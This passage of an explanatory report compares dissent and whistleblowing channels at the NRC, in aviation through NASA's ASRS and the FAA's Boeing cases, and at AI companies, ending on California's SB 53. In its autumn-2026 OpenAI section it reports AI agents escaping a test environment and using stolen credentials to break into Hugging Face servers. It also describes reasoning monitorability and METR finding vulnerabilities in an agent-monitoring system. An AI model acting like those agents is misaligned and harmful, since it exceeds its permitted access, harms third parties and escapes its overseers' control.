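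The process has often been slow. The 2023 directive set goals of 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in total. An older case took roughly that long just to reach appeal. *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008) appointed a panel in November 2008 to review a dissent about how the agency was closing the safety issue of whether debris from a broken pipe could block a reactor's emergency cooling water. The dissent was on appeal by July 2009, and the NRC (2010) released the file in June 2010.

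### Did dissenters suffer for it?

In a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission survey of people who had filed formal objections, three-quarters reported getting poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). In addition, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought the agency had passed them over for promotion. Only 32% said managers had fully considered their views.

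The survey must have been small, because few people file dissents, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. A poor review after a dissent also wasn't necessarily caused by it. But the NRC's inspector general confirmed several of the claims about reviews, so at least some of the complaints were justified.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. In 2015, 13% said that fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of law. The group's *Chillin’ at the NRC* describes another survey, in which nearly a fifth expected a differing professional opinion to have negative consequences for the person who filed it.

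The NRC conducted its own study of reprisal. According to Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Renee Pedersen wrote the study. She had run both dissent procedures for many years and retired in January 2018, the month the study circulated inside the agency. David Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

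The NRC's study, released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that fear of reprisal might be stopping employees from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a chilled work environment. Lochbaum disagreed, and the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the NRC had intervened at power plants where fewer workers reported fear. This objection is strong because the NRC acted at Watts Bar when operators believed they would face retaliation, and its own study treated perceived reprisal as just as important as actual reprisal.

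The NRC removed the most relevant data from the public version, namely the response rates and answers of people who had filed dissents. Few people had filed them, and some of their names were already public, so the figures could have identified individuals.

In a 2019 reply to Congress, *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, the NRC described the study as neither a consensus product nor the agency's final conclusion. It had still acted on seven of the nine recommendations. It planned a month-long campaign to promote the dissent procedures, reviewed its training, and was working on a neutral way to investigate employees' retaliation complaints. It also reported that willingness to use the procedures had stayed level or risen slightly in recent surveys. By 2023 it had a written policy for handling retaliation complaints from its own staff.

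### Faster reviews from 2026

In March 2026 the NRC changed the procedures again, this time to speed them up. Employees file about ten or fewer dissents a year, but these can cause long delays, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, down from an average of 59, and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21, down from a goal of 135.

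Letting reviewers work on a dissent full time, instead of adding it to their normal duties, seems sensible and accounts for some of the time saved. A quick answer probably also helps someone who has challenged her managers. In two trials the NRC took an average of 7.5 business days, but both cases were non-concurrences. A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted, so it may well need more work.

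The riskier change is a new screening step that ranks each dissent by its importance for safety before the full review and gives the most serious ones more resources. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said many past dissents were "not all that safety significant". Congress had also told the agency to make delays proportionate to the safety issue at stake. But dissenters and their managers often disagree about how much a problem matters for safety. If an NRC engineer dissents because she thinks her colleagues were wrong to accept a valve test, a screener who trusts the test will probably rank her dissent as minor.

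## Confidential incident reports and whistleblowing in aviation

The nuclear regulator both reads workers' reports and punishes plant operators, but American aviation gives these jobs to separate agencies for at least some reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send accounts of near misses, including their own mistakes, to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. Complaints about what an airline or aircraft maker has done usually go to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, while the FAA received 11 whistleblower tips about Boeing in 2023.

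### Why the reports go to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

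The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975, and NASA has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the FAA wanted an organisation separate from the bodies that enforce the rules and investigate accidents. Pilots would presumably have been wary of describing their errors to the agency that can suspend their licences. The FAA pays for the system and encourages reports by waiving some penalties for those who submit them.

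### From the form to the alert

Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and descends 500 feet too low. She fills in a form on the ASRS website, with her name and address in a section at the top called the identification strip. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days and decide how to handle it. ASRS analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired. If her co-pilot also filed a report, the analysts combine the two into one record. An analyst may phone her to clear something up.

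NASA makes a confidential report anonymous by removing everything that could identify the reporter. It returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of the report and destroys the original.

This procedure solves two problems with anonymous hotlines. Analysts can question the pilot while they still have her phone number, and she can later prove that she filed a report, even though NASA no longer knows who she is. Also, nobody can force NASA to reveal a name it has destroyed. But analysts can't go back to her a year later if a similar report makes them wonder about a detail in hers.

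Analysts screened about 408 reports per working day in 2023. They screen every report but fully analyze only some, which then enter the public database. The briefing does not give the share of reports that are fully analyzed.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it. It issues bulletins for urgent problems and "For Your Information" notices for the rest, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. From 2014 to 2023 it received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. A quarter of the alerts concerned the condition of airport facilities.

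In one 2023 case, NASA passed on a concern about a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting. An FAA office confirmed that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions, and said it should have them corrected by October. The system works best for reports like this, because anyone can check the fault by comparing two charts, and fixing it costs very little.

NASA has no authority to correct problems itself. It says the confidential reports contributed to some larger reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical stages of a flight. But it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

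### Immunity for honest mistakes

The terms of the waiver come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular that is still in force. The FAA regards filing a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude". Since NASA does not pass on her name, the pilot needs the waiver only if the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way, such as from a controller. The FAA may then still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

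- She broke the rule inadvertently, not deliberately.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip gives her the proof she needs for the last condition.

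NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. It forwards them to the relevant agencies with the name of the person who filed them. This is harsh on a pilot who reports a hard landing without realizing that it counts as an accident.

The waiver also covers only FAA penalties. It does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot if the airline finds out what happened.

### Why the counts are not rates of danger

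ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. In 2025 it averaged 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025). That rate would produce about 132,000 reports for the year. The total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million by April 2026.

These numbers are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and by 2023 they had risen 62% from that low, though flying had not become 62% more dangerous. Even the number of reports per flight would depend on how many people chose to report.

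Incident reports to a programme for charter operators declined in 2025. The Air Charter Safety Foundation suggested seasonal effects, better training and better compliance as possible reasons, but warned that employees might have been reporting a smaller share of incidents. AIN thought underreporting was more likely, because the number of reports to NASA's programme had stayed high.

The waiver probably also skews which events get reported. A pilot has a strong reason to file within 10 days if a controller sees her stray from her assigned altitude, but much less to gain from reporting a missed checklist item that nobody noticed. Several people may report the same event, and NASA does not check whether reports are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

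A few reports can show that a hazard exists and how people encounter it, which is often sufficient to fix a confusing chart. They can't show whether the hazard is more common at one airport than another, or whether it is getting worse.

Most of the reports come from people who operate aircraft. Pilots sent 69% of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, and mechanics sent 3%. NASA's breakdown has no separate category for people who design and build aircraft.

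### Sam Salehpour and the gaps in the 787

In January 2024, lawyers for Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, wrote to the FAA about his concerns about how Boeing assembled the 787 Dreamliner. In April he went public and testified to a Senate panel.

Boeing builds the 787's fuselage from large carbon-composite sections. Workers are supposed to fill any gap between sections wider than 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a sheet or two of paper, with thin pieces called shims. Salehpour said that workers had instead used excessive force to push the sections together. According to CBS News' *FAA investigating Boeing whistleblower claims about 787 Dreamliner*, he also said that they had left drilling debris in the joints and deformed the composite material. He feared that the joints would wear out early and that the aircraft could eventually break apart.

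He based much of this on Boeing's own data. He said detailed inspections of 26 aircraft had found oversized gaps without the required shims nearly 99% of the time. ArcaMax's *Boeing says no 787 safety risk after whistleblower raises troubling claims* includes both his figures and Boeing's reply.

According to The Chronicle's *New Boeing whistleblower alleges serious structural flaws on 787 and 777 jets*, Boeing had already found the gaps in 2020. It largely stopped delivering 787s for almost two years, at a projected cost of $6.3 billion, until the FAA approved its fix in August 2022. The dispute was over whether the gaps were dangerous, especially in the nearly 1,000 aircraft already flying with them.

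Boeing had two main pieces of evidence that the gaps in the 787's airframe were not a fatigue risk. From 2010 to 2015, it put a test airframe that it said had the same gaps through 165,000 simulated flights and found no fatigue damage. The average 787 makes about 600 flights a year and would take 275 years to fly that many. Boeing also said that 671 of the more than 1,100 aircraft in service had been through their six-year inspections, with no fatigue found in the airframes (Hamilton (2024), in *Boeing defends 787, 777 against whistleblower charges*).

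The test is strong evidence, but it used only one airframe, and the gaps in later aircraft could be worse. The inspections are weaker evidence because fatigue takes time to develop and only eight aircraft had reached their 12-year inspection. Boeing's chief structures engineer also acknowledged that the company was still discussing some of the gap issues with the FAA.

The best support for Boeing came from Hart-Smith, a former senior technical fellow who had been sidelined after criticising the 787 programme and had no obvious reason to protect the company. He used the same measurements as Salehpour to calculate how much strain closing a gap would put on the skin. He concluded that damage would begin at a gap of just over 0.1 inches, according to The Daily Herald's *Ex-Boeing engineer sidelined after a 787 critique defends troubled plane*. That is about 20 times the specification and well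 above any gap that Boeing had measured. However, Hart-Smith did not have all of Boeing's data, and his calculation does not cover drilling debris.

On the published evidence, Salehpour was right that many aircraft did not meet Boeing's specification, but probably wrong that the gaps alone required grounding the fleet. A Boeing spokesman also distinguished conformity from safety, saying of the aircraft Boeing had held back for repair that the company could not deliver aircraft that "do not conform – even if they are safe".

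Salehpour said that Boeing retaliated by moving him from the 787 to the 777, where he raised concerns about assembly too. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he also alleged threats. Boeing denied retaliating against him.

### The FAA's unpublished conclusion

The FAA opened an investigation in March 2024. That December, an investigator told Salehpour's lawyer, Debra Katz, that the final report was finished. The investigator could not give details, but Katz understood from the conversation that the FAA had substantiated many of her client's concerns, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*. The FAA was supposed to issue the report immediately but had not done so by June 2025, when Katz wrote to demand its release. The agency does not appear to have published it since.

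So the only public account of the FAA's findings comes from the lawyer for the man who complained. Even if she understood the investigator correctly, "substantiated" might mean only that the FAA confirmed that workers forced sections together and left debris in the joints, while agreeing with Boeing that the aircraft were safe. It might also mean that the FAA found a real danger. Passengers, airlines, and other Boeing engineers deciding whether to report something similar need to know which.

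The FAA's record with Boeing gives outsiders little reason to be reassured when the agency says nothing. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* concluded that those processes were not effective.

In August 2026 the FAA ordered repeated inspections of a wing joint on some 787s after a Boeing investigation found gaps around shims that could start fatigue cracks (de Vries (2026), in *FAA Orders Repeat Wing Inspections on Boeing 787s Over a Manufacturing Defect*). The order covers 77 aircraft, according to AIAA's *FAA Mandates 787 Inspections After Wing Shim Issue Raises Fatigue Concerns* (2026). It concerns a different joint, so it does not prove Salehpour right about the fuselage, but it does show that badly fitted shims on a 787 can be a safety concern.

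### Tips before and after the door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. Four bolts that should have held it were missing.

From the door panel blowout in January 2024 to the end of May, the FAA received 126 whistleblower tips about Boeing, or about 26 a month, compared with 11 in all of 2023 (Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024)). Latin Times reports a total of more than 200 for 2024, which would mean that tips slowed to just over ten a month after May. Boeing (2024) reported that submissions to its internal channel, Speak Up, were up more than 500% in the first two months of the year compared with the same months of 2023, after it had encouraged employees to raise concerns.

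Tips rose nearly 30-fold, but conditions in Boeing's factories can't have worsened that much so quickly. Some workers had probably known about problems for years and decided that someone would now listen. Others may have sent weaker tips because Boeing was in the news. Either way, the 11 tips in 2023 were a very poor guide to conditions in the factories.

Whistleblower complaints to the FAA often achieved little. The Seattle Times examined 728 complaints from across the industry between 2020 and 2023. The FAA dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding (Schweller, 2025, *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*). About 8.5% (roughly 62) led to a finding that someone had broken the rules (AVweb, *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*). The FAA disputes parts of the analysis, and some of the complaints it dismissed lacked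 enough information or repeated earlier ones. The 8.5% figure also excludes warnings about dangers that broke no rule.

### A pilot's slip and an employer's decision

People report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because the agency they fear, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has promised not to punish them. A pilot who flew too low worries mainly about her licence, which the FAA controls, so its promise matters a great deal to her.

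An engineer who thinks his employer is building aircraft badly has usually broken no rule himself, so the immunity the FAA offers does not help him. He is afraid of his managers, and the FAA can't promise that a company such as Boeing will not move him to another job. If it does, he has to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA, which rarely finds that aviation employees' complaints have merit.

Salehpour could have sent his concerns to NASA, since the FAA's circular invites anyone to report actual or potential safety problems. NASA would have removed his name and could have sent an alert to the FAA. But an alert that used inspection data from 26 aircraft might well have narrowed the source to the few people who worked with that data. NASA would not have checked whether he was right, and Boeing had already spent years defending its view of the gaps. Unlike a chart error, which one person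 can spot, a dispute like this needs investigators with access to the factory and the authority to demand test results.

In internal channels, the people with access to the facts may also be the people complained about. According to Quartz, an expert panel convened by the FAA found that the Boeing managers who evaluated employees also investigated their safety reports, which added to the fear of retaliation. Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at Boeing's 737 factory, alleges that managers told staff to delete records of defective parts. He reported this through Boeing's Speak Up channel, and says that months later the company sent his report to the same group of managers he had complained about. *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes his account.

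The same memo describes how differently the government handled two complaints from John Barnett, a quality manager at the 787 factory in South Carolina. In January 2017 he told the FAA that the factory was losing track of defective parts. Two months later the FAA confirmed that staff had not followed approved procedures and that 53 parts were missing. The retaliation complaint he also filed in 2017 was still unresolved in March 2024, when he died by suicide during the week he was giving evidence in the case.

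ASRS gives the least protection to people whose reports concern both an employer's decision and their own conduct. In the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Anonymous Boeing Employee Letter to PSI* (2024), a former mechanic wrote that managers had pressed employees to sign off work on the 787's fuselage without inspecting it. Someone who gave in to that pressure would know which inspections were skipped. But signing for a skipped inspection is deliberate, so the FAA's waiver would not apply. If the false signature was a crime, NASA would also forward the report with the reporter's name on it.

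## OpenAI and its safety staff, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began to warn publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. Boeing's engineers could take their concerns to a regulator with the power to inspect the factory, but no US agency had comparable powers over AI companies. Many of the OpenAI employees' concerns also involved nothing illegal. For example, former staff alleged that OpenAI had deployed its GPT-4 model in India earlier than its own safety procedures allowed, which would not necessarily break any law.

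That left the company itself, outside experts and the public. OpenAI's contracts made the last of these very expensive.

### Equity in exchange for silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity. In 2024, departing employees faced losing vested equity, which they had already earned, unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with nearly $2 million at stake, refused to sign the agreement, which would have lasted for life, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

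After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. It later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, that it would not do so regardless of what they had signed, and that it had updated its documents.

Even if OpenAI never cancelled any equity, the threat could still have worked, because the company had no reason to carry it out against someone who signed and kept quiet. Kokotajlo also stood to lose more by speaking than most successful SEC whistleblowers receive. The average SEC award in fiscal 2025 was about $1.3 million.

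Ordinary retaliation law would have been little help to him, because it mainly protects specific reports of wrongdoing and he wanted to keep the freedom to criticise OpenAI in general.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces the text. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

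- **Criticism:** Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- **An anonymous channel:** Current and former employees should have a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- **Open discussion:** Employees should be free to raise concerns with the same bodies, or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
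- **Public disclosure as a last resort:** Companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The word "verifiably" matters because an employee should be able to check that the company cannot trace her. Barclays had a written policy protecting anonymous reporters, but its chief executive still told the security department to identify one. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, which suggests they didn't think a promise was enough.

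The independent organisation was meant to solve a different problem, which is that the company's own experts may have designed the safety test that an employee thinks is too weak. An outside body with the right expertise could judge the test without answering to the company's managers.

Companies would have the most reason to object to the fourth request, because an employee would have to decide for herself that the other processes had failed. If she were wrong, she might give valuable details to competitors or hackers. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

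OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by members of its board, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These partly met the second request, but a company hotline does not connect an employee with a regulator or an independent expert.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, credited the company for dropping the non-disparagement terms. But he warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*).

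### The complaint to the SEC

Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements, and the complaint became public in July 2024. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up any right to a whistleblower award and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If so, the agreements probably broke SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding people from contacting the SEC. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

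The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint. That does not show the complaint was wrong, since the agency can close an inquiry without explaining why.

The complaint added to the pressure from Congress. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of the company's actions. They asked for details of its whistleblower protections so they could judge whether the federal government needed to intervene. In a separate letter to the company, published by Senator Schatz's office, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers. They asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself and, if so, to whom its channels reported.

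### What the companies' own policies offer

OpenAI has since published its Raising Concerns Policy. Employees can take concerns to managers, the human resources or legal teams, or the hotline, where they can remain anonymous. The company promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith, and it recognises their right to go to government agencies.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a narrower but more technical approach in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. Anthropic also promised a way to take reports about that executive's conduct to the board, and said that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation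 and offers a helpline that accepts anonymous reports, but Google wrote the code for the whole company, not specifically for AI risks.

Anthropic's rule about the executive is a sensible precaution. At Boeing, a quality investigator said the company had sent his report to the managers he was complaining about. But a channel for reporting breaches of a safety policy may not suit someone who thinks the policy itself is too weak. The engineer who doubts the valve test would have the same trouble with a channel that accepted only reports of skipped tests.

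None of these documents shows how well the channels work. The SEC, the nuclear regulator and NAVEX publish figures on how many reports arrive and what happens to some of them. Similar figures from AI companies would show whether staff use the channels, though a company with very few reports might have to combine several years of figures to avoid exposing anyone.

### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI had also dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before the autumn of 2026. In April 2024 it fired two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was not clear what they had leaked.

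Aschenbrenner later gave his side in a podcast interview, which thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo criticising the company's security and had refused to sign a staff letter calling for the board to resign. He said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive. More than a week later, OpenAI had not responded to his account. Without its side, outsiders cannot tell whether the document was the real reason for firing him or a pretext.

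In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is very hard to prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. It is also hard for a company to prove publicly that it was not, because the evidence may involve other employees' private complaints.

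### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

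On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team.

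OpenAI said of the three dismissed safety researchers on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and denied any retaliation. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reports by TechCrunch and CNBC.

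The researchers gave much more detail, in posts on X and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood |
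| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He coordinated with board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

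Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so people or other programs can check it for signs of misbehaviour. That safeguard weakens if new designs do more of the reasoning in a form nobody can read. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, published an article about concerns over the technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model. The three researchers deny being the source. They point out that the leak undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

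### What is known and what is not

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after accusing them of mishandling information. Wang agrees that she opened an executive's email, and Korbak and Balesni agree that they had extensive contact with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke the rules, and whether the alleged violations were the real reason for the dismissals.

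OpenAI has not disclosed which policies it means, what information it thinks the researchers mishandled or who received it. The researchers also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them. If the memo played a part in the decision, they had no chance to respond to that accusation.

On the public evidence, contact with outside organisations probably played some part in Korbak's and Balesni's dismissals. Both say OpenAI told them so, and the spokesperson's claim that the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an evaluator implies that such sharing was at least part of it. Korbak says the company gave him his reason only verbally, so outsiders can't check the wording. None of this shows that OpenAI wanted to punish them for their views on safety.

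CNBC reported that all three had posted on X in September, either calling on AI companies to pace the development of advanced AI or highlighting safety concerns. The posts are weak evidence of retaliation, because 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing, according to the researchers' own letter, and OpenAI could have punished any of them for the same view. The three may have stood out more than most, though, since Wang had coined the term "pacing" and Balesni was seeking limits on designs that OpenAI might want to use.

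The two accounts may also be more compatible than they look. The researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time" and that they had acted within the norms at the time. OpenAI might have had a written rule against what Korbak did that everyone working on the investigation routinely ignored. If so, the most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same thing.

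*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) is much harsher. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, and two co-writers note that Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea on 12 September, less than three weeks before the firings became public. In their view, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's silence about its reasons for the firings, but it assumes that the researchers shared the kind of information Altman had promised to share.

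The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it does not seem to have done so. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR published the results, including several new vulnerabilities, on 22 October. Some of that work may have taken place before the firings. METR's list of publications up to early November includes no statement about the firings, and no court or outside investigator appears to have examined them.

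### Work, whistleblowing or a leak?

Suppose an AI company assigns a researcher to answer an outside evaluator's questions after an incident. On Monday she sends the logs the company has agreed to share. On Tuesday the evaluator asks why nobody noticed the problem sooner, and she explains that her team had warned managers about weak monitoring two months earlier. On Wednesday she sends a memo about the same weakness in an unreleased model, because she thinks the evaluator can't judge the risk without it.

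Monday's message is ordinary work, and the company would probably call Wednesday's a leak. Tuesday's conversation is the most like whistleblowing and perhaps the most useful to the evaluator, but it is the hardest to classify. The researcher might not notice a difference between the three, since she was answering the same person's questions about the same problem.

Most whistleblower laws are hard to apply to the conversation. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, does not protect reports to a private nonprofit such as METR. She could argue that the evaluator was working for the company, so telling it was much like telling a supervisor, but that argument is untested. Weak monitoring may also not be wrongdoing the Act covers. Whether newer laws written for AI companies would protect her is a separate matter.

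Her job creates another difficulty, because US courts have sometimes refused to treat employees as whistleblowers when they raised problems as part of their normal duties. The courts reasoned that these employees were only doing what they were paid to do. This reasoning can deny protection to people in her position, who are the most likely to say something their managers dislike because their job is to explain failures to outsiders.

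Even if a law covered the conversation, the company would find it unusually easy to argue that it would have fired her anyway. Her warning and her alleged misconduct were part of the same conversation, so the company can say that it objected to how she shared the information, not to the warning. There may also be nobody in a similar role to compare her with. If a company instead fires a clerk for lateness after she reports a false invoice, the report and the alleged misconduct are separate, and investigators can compare her with other late employees.

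Companies have good reasons to control what evaluators learn. Details of an unreleased model could help a competitor, and a description of a weak monitoring system could help an attacker. Evaluators can also have security problems, and METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Talking with people at rival companies is riskier still, and Balesni's work may well have involved such talks.

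An employee who removes sensitive details first, as both Balesni and Aschenbrenner say they did, may still disagree with the company about what is sensitive. The company can also decide what was sensitive afterward, when it knows how embarrassing the information turned out to be.

A written agreement on what the researcher may share, with a named person to ask when in doubt, would remove much of this uncertainty. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI may have sound reasons not to discuss three individuals publicly, including their privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but it could publish those rules without discussing anyone. According to the internal memo, the company agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

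Until employees know the rules, they have good reason to tell evaluators less than the company officially allows. Wang said the message to the remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why". No US regulator appears to have sent an AI company anything like the NRC's chilling effect letters.

### Jacob Coxon goes public

On 8 September 2026, about three weeks before the OpenAI dismissals, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

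*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. Several current Anthropic employees backed his warning publicly, under their own names. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" They presumably didn't expect to lose their jobs for agreeing with a former colleague who had criticised the company. However, Anthropic's leaders had often described AI as dangerous, so agreeing with Coxon may have been safer than criticising a particular decision by a manager.

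Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI development, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said they thought Coxon was wrong. The Republican leaders who controlled Congress showed little sign of urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections.

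The immediate result was a great deal of attention and several proposals, but no new law. An internal hotline could not have drawn that much attention. Coxon also had a strong case for speaking publicly, because he was criticising the direction of the whole industry. Reporting to Anthropic's managers would have made little sense when part of his complaint was that the companies were racing each other.

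Going public works much less well for a specific technical warning. Coxon's main claims were about what AI might soon be able to do and what its developers believed, so he could make them without revealing a secret design or test result. He also gave politicians little that an investigator could check. A researcher who thinks a particular monitoring system has a dangerous flaw would have to publish confidential details to convince outsiders, and those details might help someone exploit the flaw before the company fixed it.

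## California's SB 53 and other whistleblower rules for AI companies

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model can report it privately to a manager or a regulator, without publishing details that might help an attacker, but her employer might still retaliate. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has protected some employees of AI companies who make such reports. Most of SB 53 is about transparency. For example, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Members of Congress have proposed broader whistleblower protections, but Congress had not enacted any by early December 2026.

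### Who can report what in California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Employees of these companies can also report dangers from their employer's smaller general-purpose models.

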